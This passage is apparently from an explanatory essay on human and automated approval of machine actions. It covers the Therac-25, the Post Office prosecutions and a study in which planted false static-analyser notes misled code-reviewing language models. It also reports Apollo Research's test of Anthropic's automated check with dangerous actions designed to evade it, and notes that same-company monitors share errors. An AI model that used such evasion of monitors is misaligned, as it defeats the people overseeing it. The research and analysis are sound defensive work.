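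Anthropic's automated check caught far more dangerous commands than people did, and it was not subject to fatigue. But a machine that checks another machine's work can also defer to it. *Trusting the Tool* (Liu and Gao, 2026) tested this on language models that look for security flaws in code. Developers often give such models notes from a static analyser, a program that examines code without running it. Liu and Gao built their own analyser and planted false notes among its results, some claiming that a missing safety check was present and others that an existing check was missing. The model had the code and could have refuted either kind of note by checking it.

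Notes that gave false reassurance about code lowered the share of real flaws that models found by up to 19 percentage points, compared with true notes about the same code. One model, deepseek-chat, recognised 75% of the flawed functions with true notes and 64% with false reassurance. False alarms never significantly lowered accuracy and often raised it, because the models looked for the supposedly missing check and found it. On repaired functions, deepseek-chat's accuracy rose from 67% with true notes to 79% with false alarms.

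Two of the first four models tested were not misled by false reassurance, but they labelled most functions as flawed whatever the notes said, so they would not be much use as checkers.

Telling the models to treat the notes as unproven did not reliably help. The best instruction worked at first but failed on new code. Having the model check each note in a separate step and then showing it which notes had failed raised one model's accuracy by 12 points when the notes were falsely reassuring, measured on 300 new pairs of functions. A second model gained about half as much, which could have been due to chance.

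The study covers only single functions in C and C++, with errors that the researchers invented, so real tools may mislead models more or less often. But it suggests that a checking program should test a tool's assurances as carefully as its warnings. When the safety company Apollo Research tested Anthropic's check with dangerous actions designed to get past it, the check missed 12% of them, and 7% after improvements. A checker built on a model similar to the agent's may also make some of the same errors, since models from the same company often do.

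The circuit that AECL added to the Therac-25 avoided this problem because it measured the beam instead of relying on what the software reported. Thirty years after the accidents, Leveson found in *The Therac-25* that engineers were still often replacing such hardware backups with software.

### Who takes the blame

When human approval fails to prevent an error, the person who gave it is easy to blame. Madeleine Clare Elish, an academic quoted by The Straits Times, calls this position a "moral crumple zone". She argues that the person in an automated system can end up absorbing the moral and legal blame, as the front of a car crumples to absorb the force of a crash. The organisation that bought the machine and set the pace of work then has less reason to change the machine or the pace.

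In an extreme case described by Kahn and colleagues, a faulty accounting system at Britain's Post Office led to the wrongful prosecution of 736 people who ran local branches. Those in charge found it easier to believe that hundreds of branch operators were stealing than that the software was wrong.

The Panama case is less clear. Panama prosecuted the physicists but not their hospital, which fits Elish's argument. However, the physicists had not verified the program's results, so they may have been partly at fault and still received more blame than they deserved.

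Organisations can answer for a machine's errors without a human approver. The first patient injured by the Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine, sued both the hospital and the manufacturer, AECL, and the case ended in a settlement. This weakens the argument that approval is needed so that somebody is responsible. A rule that makes one person responsible may also make it harder to hold the organisation to account.

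### When approval works

Approval can prevent an error only if the machine waits for it. If the harm takes less than a second, as it did in Tyler, an automatic safeguard has to act before a person can. Bainbridge applied the same reasoning to plants where failures develop within seconds, and argued that nobody should build such a plant if engineers can't provide a reliable automatic response and the consequences of failure are unacceptable.

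The approver also needs enough time to review every request. If a Therac-25 operator had spent five minutes investigating each of 40 pauses in a day, the investigations would have taken three hours and 20 minutes. Mitchell and colleagues recommend letting an agent act freely within fixed limits and grouping related actions into one review, so that people have fewer decisions to make and more time for each.

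Approvers need information that does not come from the machine. The two Tyler accidents are close to a natural experiment, because the same operator saw the same message on the same machine three weeks apart. In March, without a working intercom, she pressed P to continue the treatment. In April, the intercom was working, and she ran into the room after hearing a loud noise and the patient moaning. He still died, but he did not receive a second burst. The operator may also have been more alert after the first accident.

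Approvers must be able to refuse in practice as well as on paper. Hager could take the Tyler machine out of service immediately, whereas the pharmacist in Sidra Aliabase's case could only advise the doctor. Spatola points out that productivity targets and pressure from superiors can make it rational for officials to accept a system's output without question. Mitchell and colleagues suggest assigning approval to someone who gains nothing from it and dropping targets that reward volume. Amazon reportedly requires senior engineers to sign off on AI-assisted changes by junior and mid-level colleagues. By this standard, the rule will work only if senior engineers can hold up a release without being penalized.

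Approvers also have to keep doing the work themselves. Bainbridge recommended a short period of manual control in every shift, or simulator practice where that is impossible, and airlines encourage pilots to fly by hand on occasion. Operators may want this too. At one plant Bainbridge knew of, managers had to be present at night or the operators would switch the process to manual. Operators cannot practice for unknown faults, so Bainbridge advised teaching them general problem-solving strategies instead of fixed responses.

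An organisation can test whether its approvers still catch errors by planting some, as Anthropic did and as Mitchell and colleagues recommend. Bainbridge warned that operators would stop trusting a computer that was made to fail more often on purpose. That is less of a worry if staff learn straight away that an error was planted, and a test does not need many. With 20 planted errors, a reviewer who catches half would typically find about ten, while one who performs like Anthropic's testers would typically find about three.
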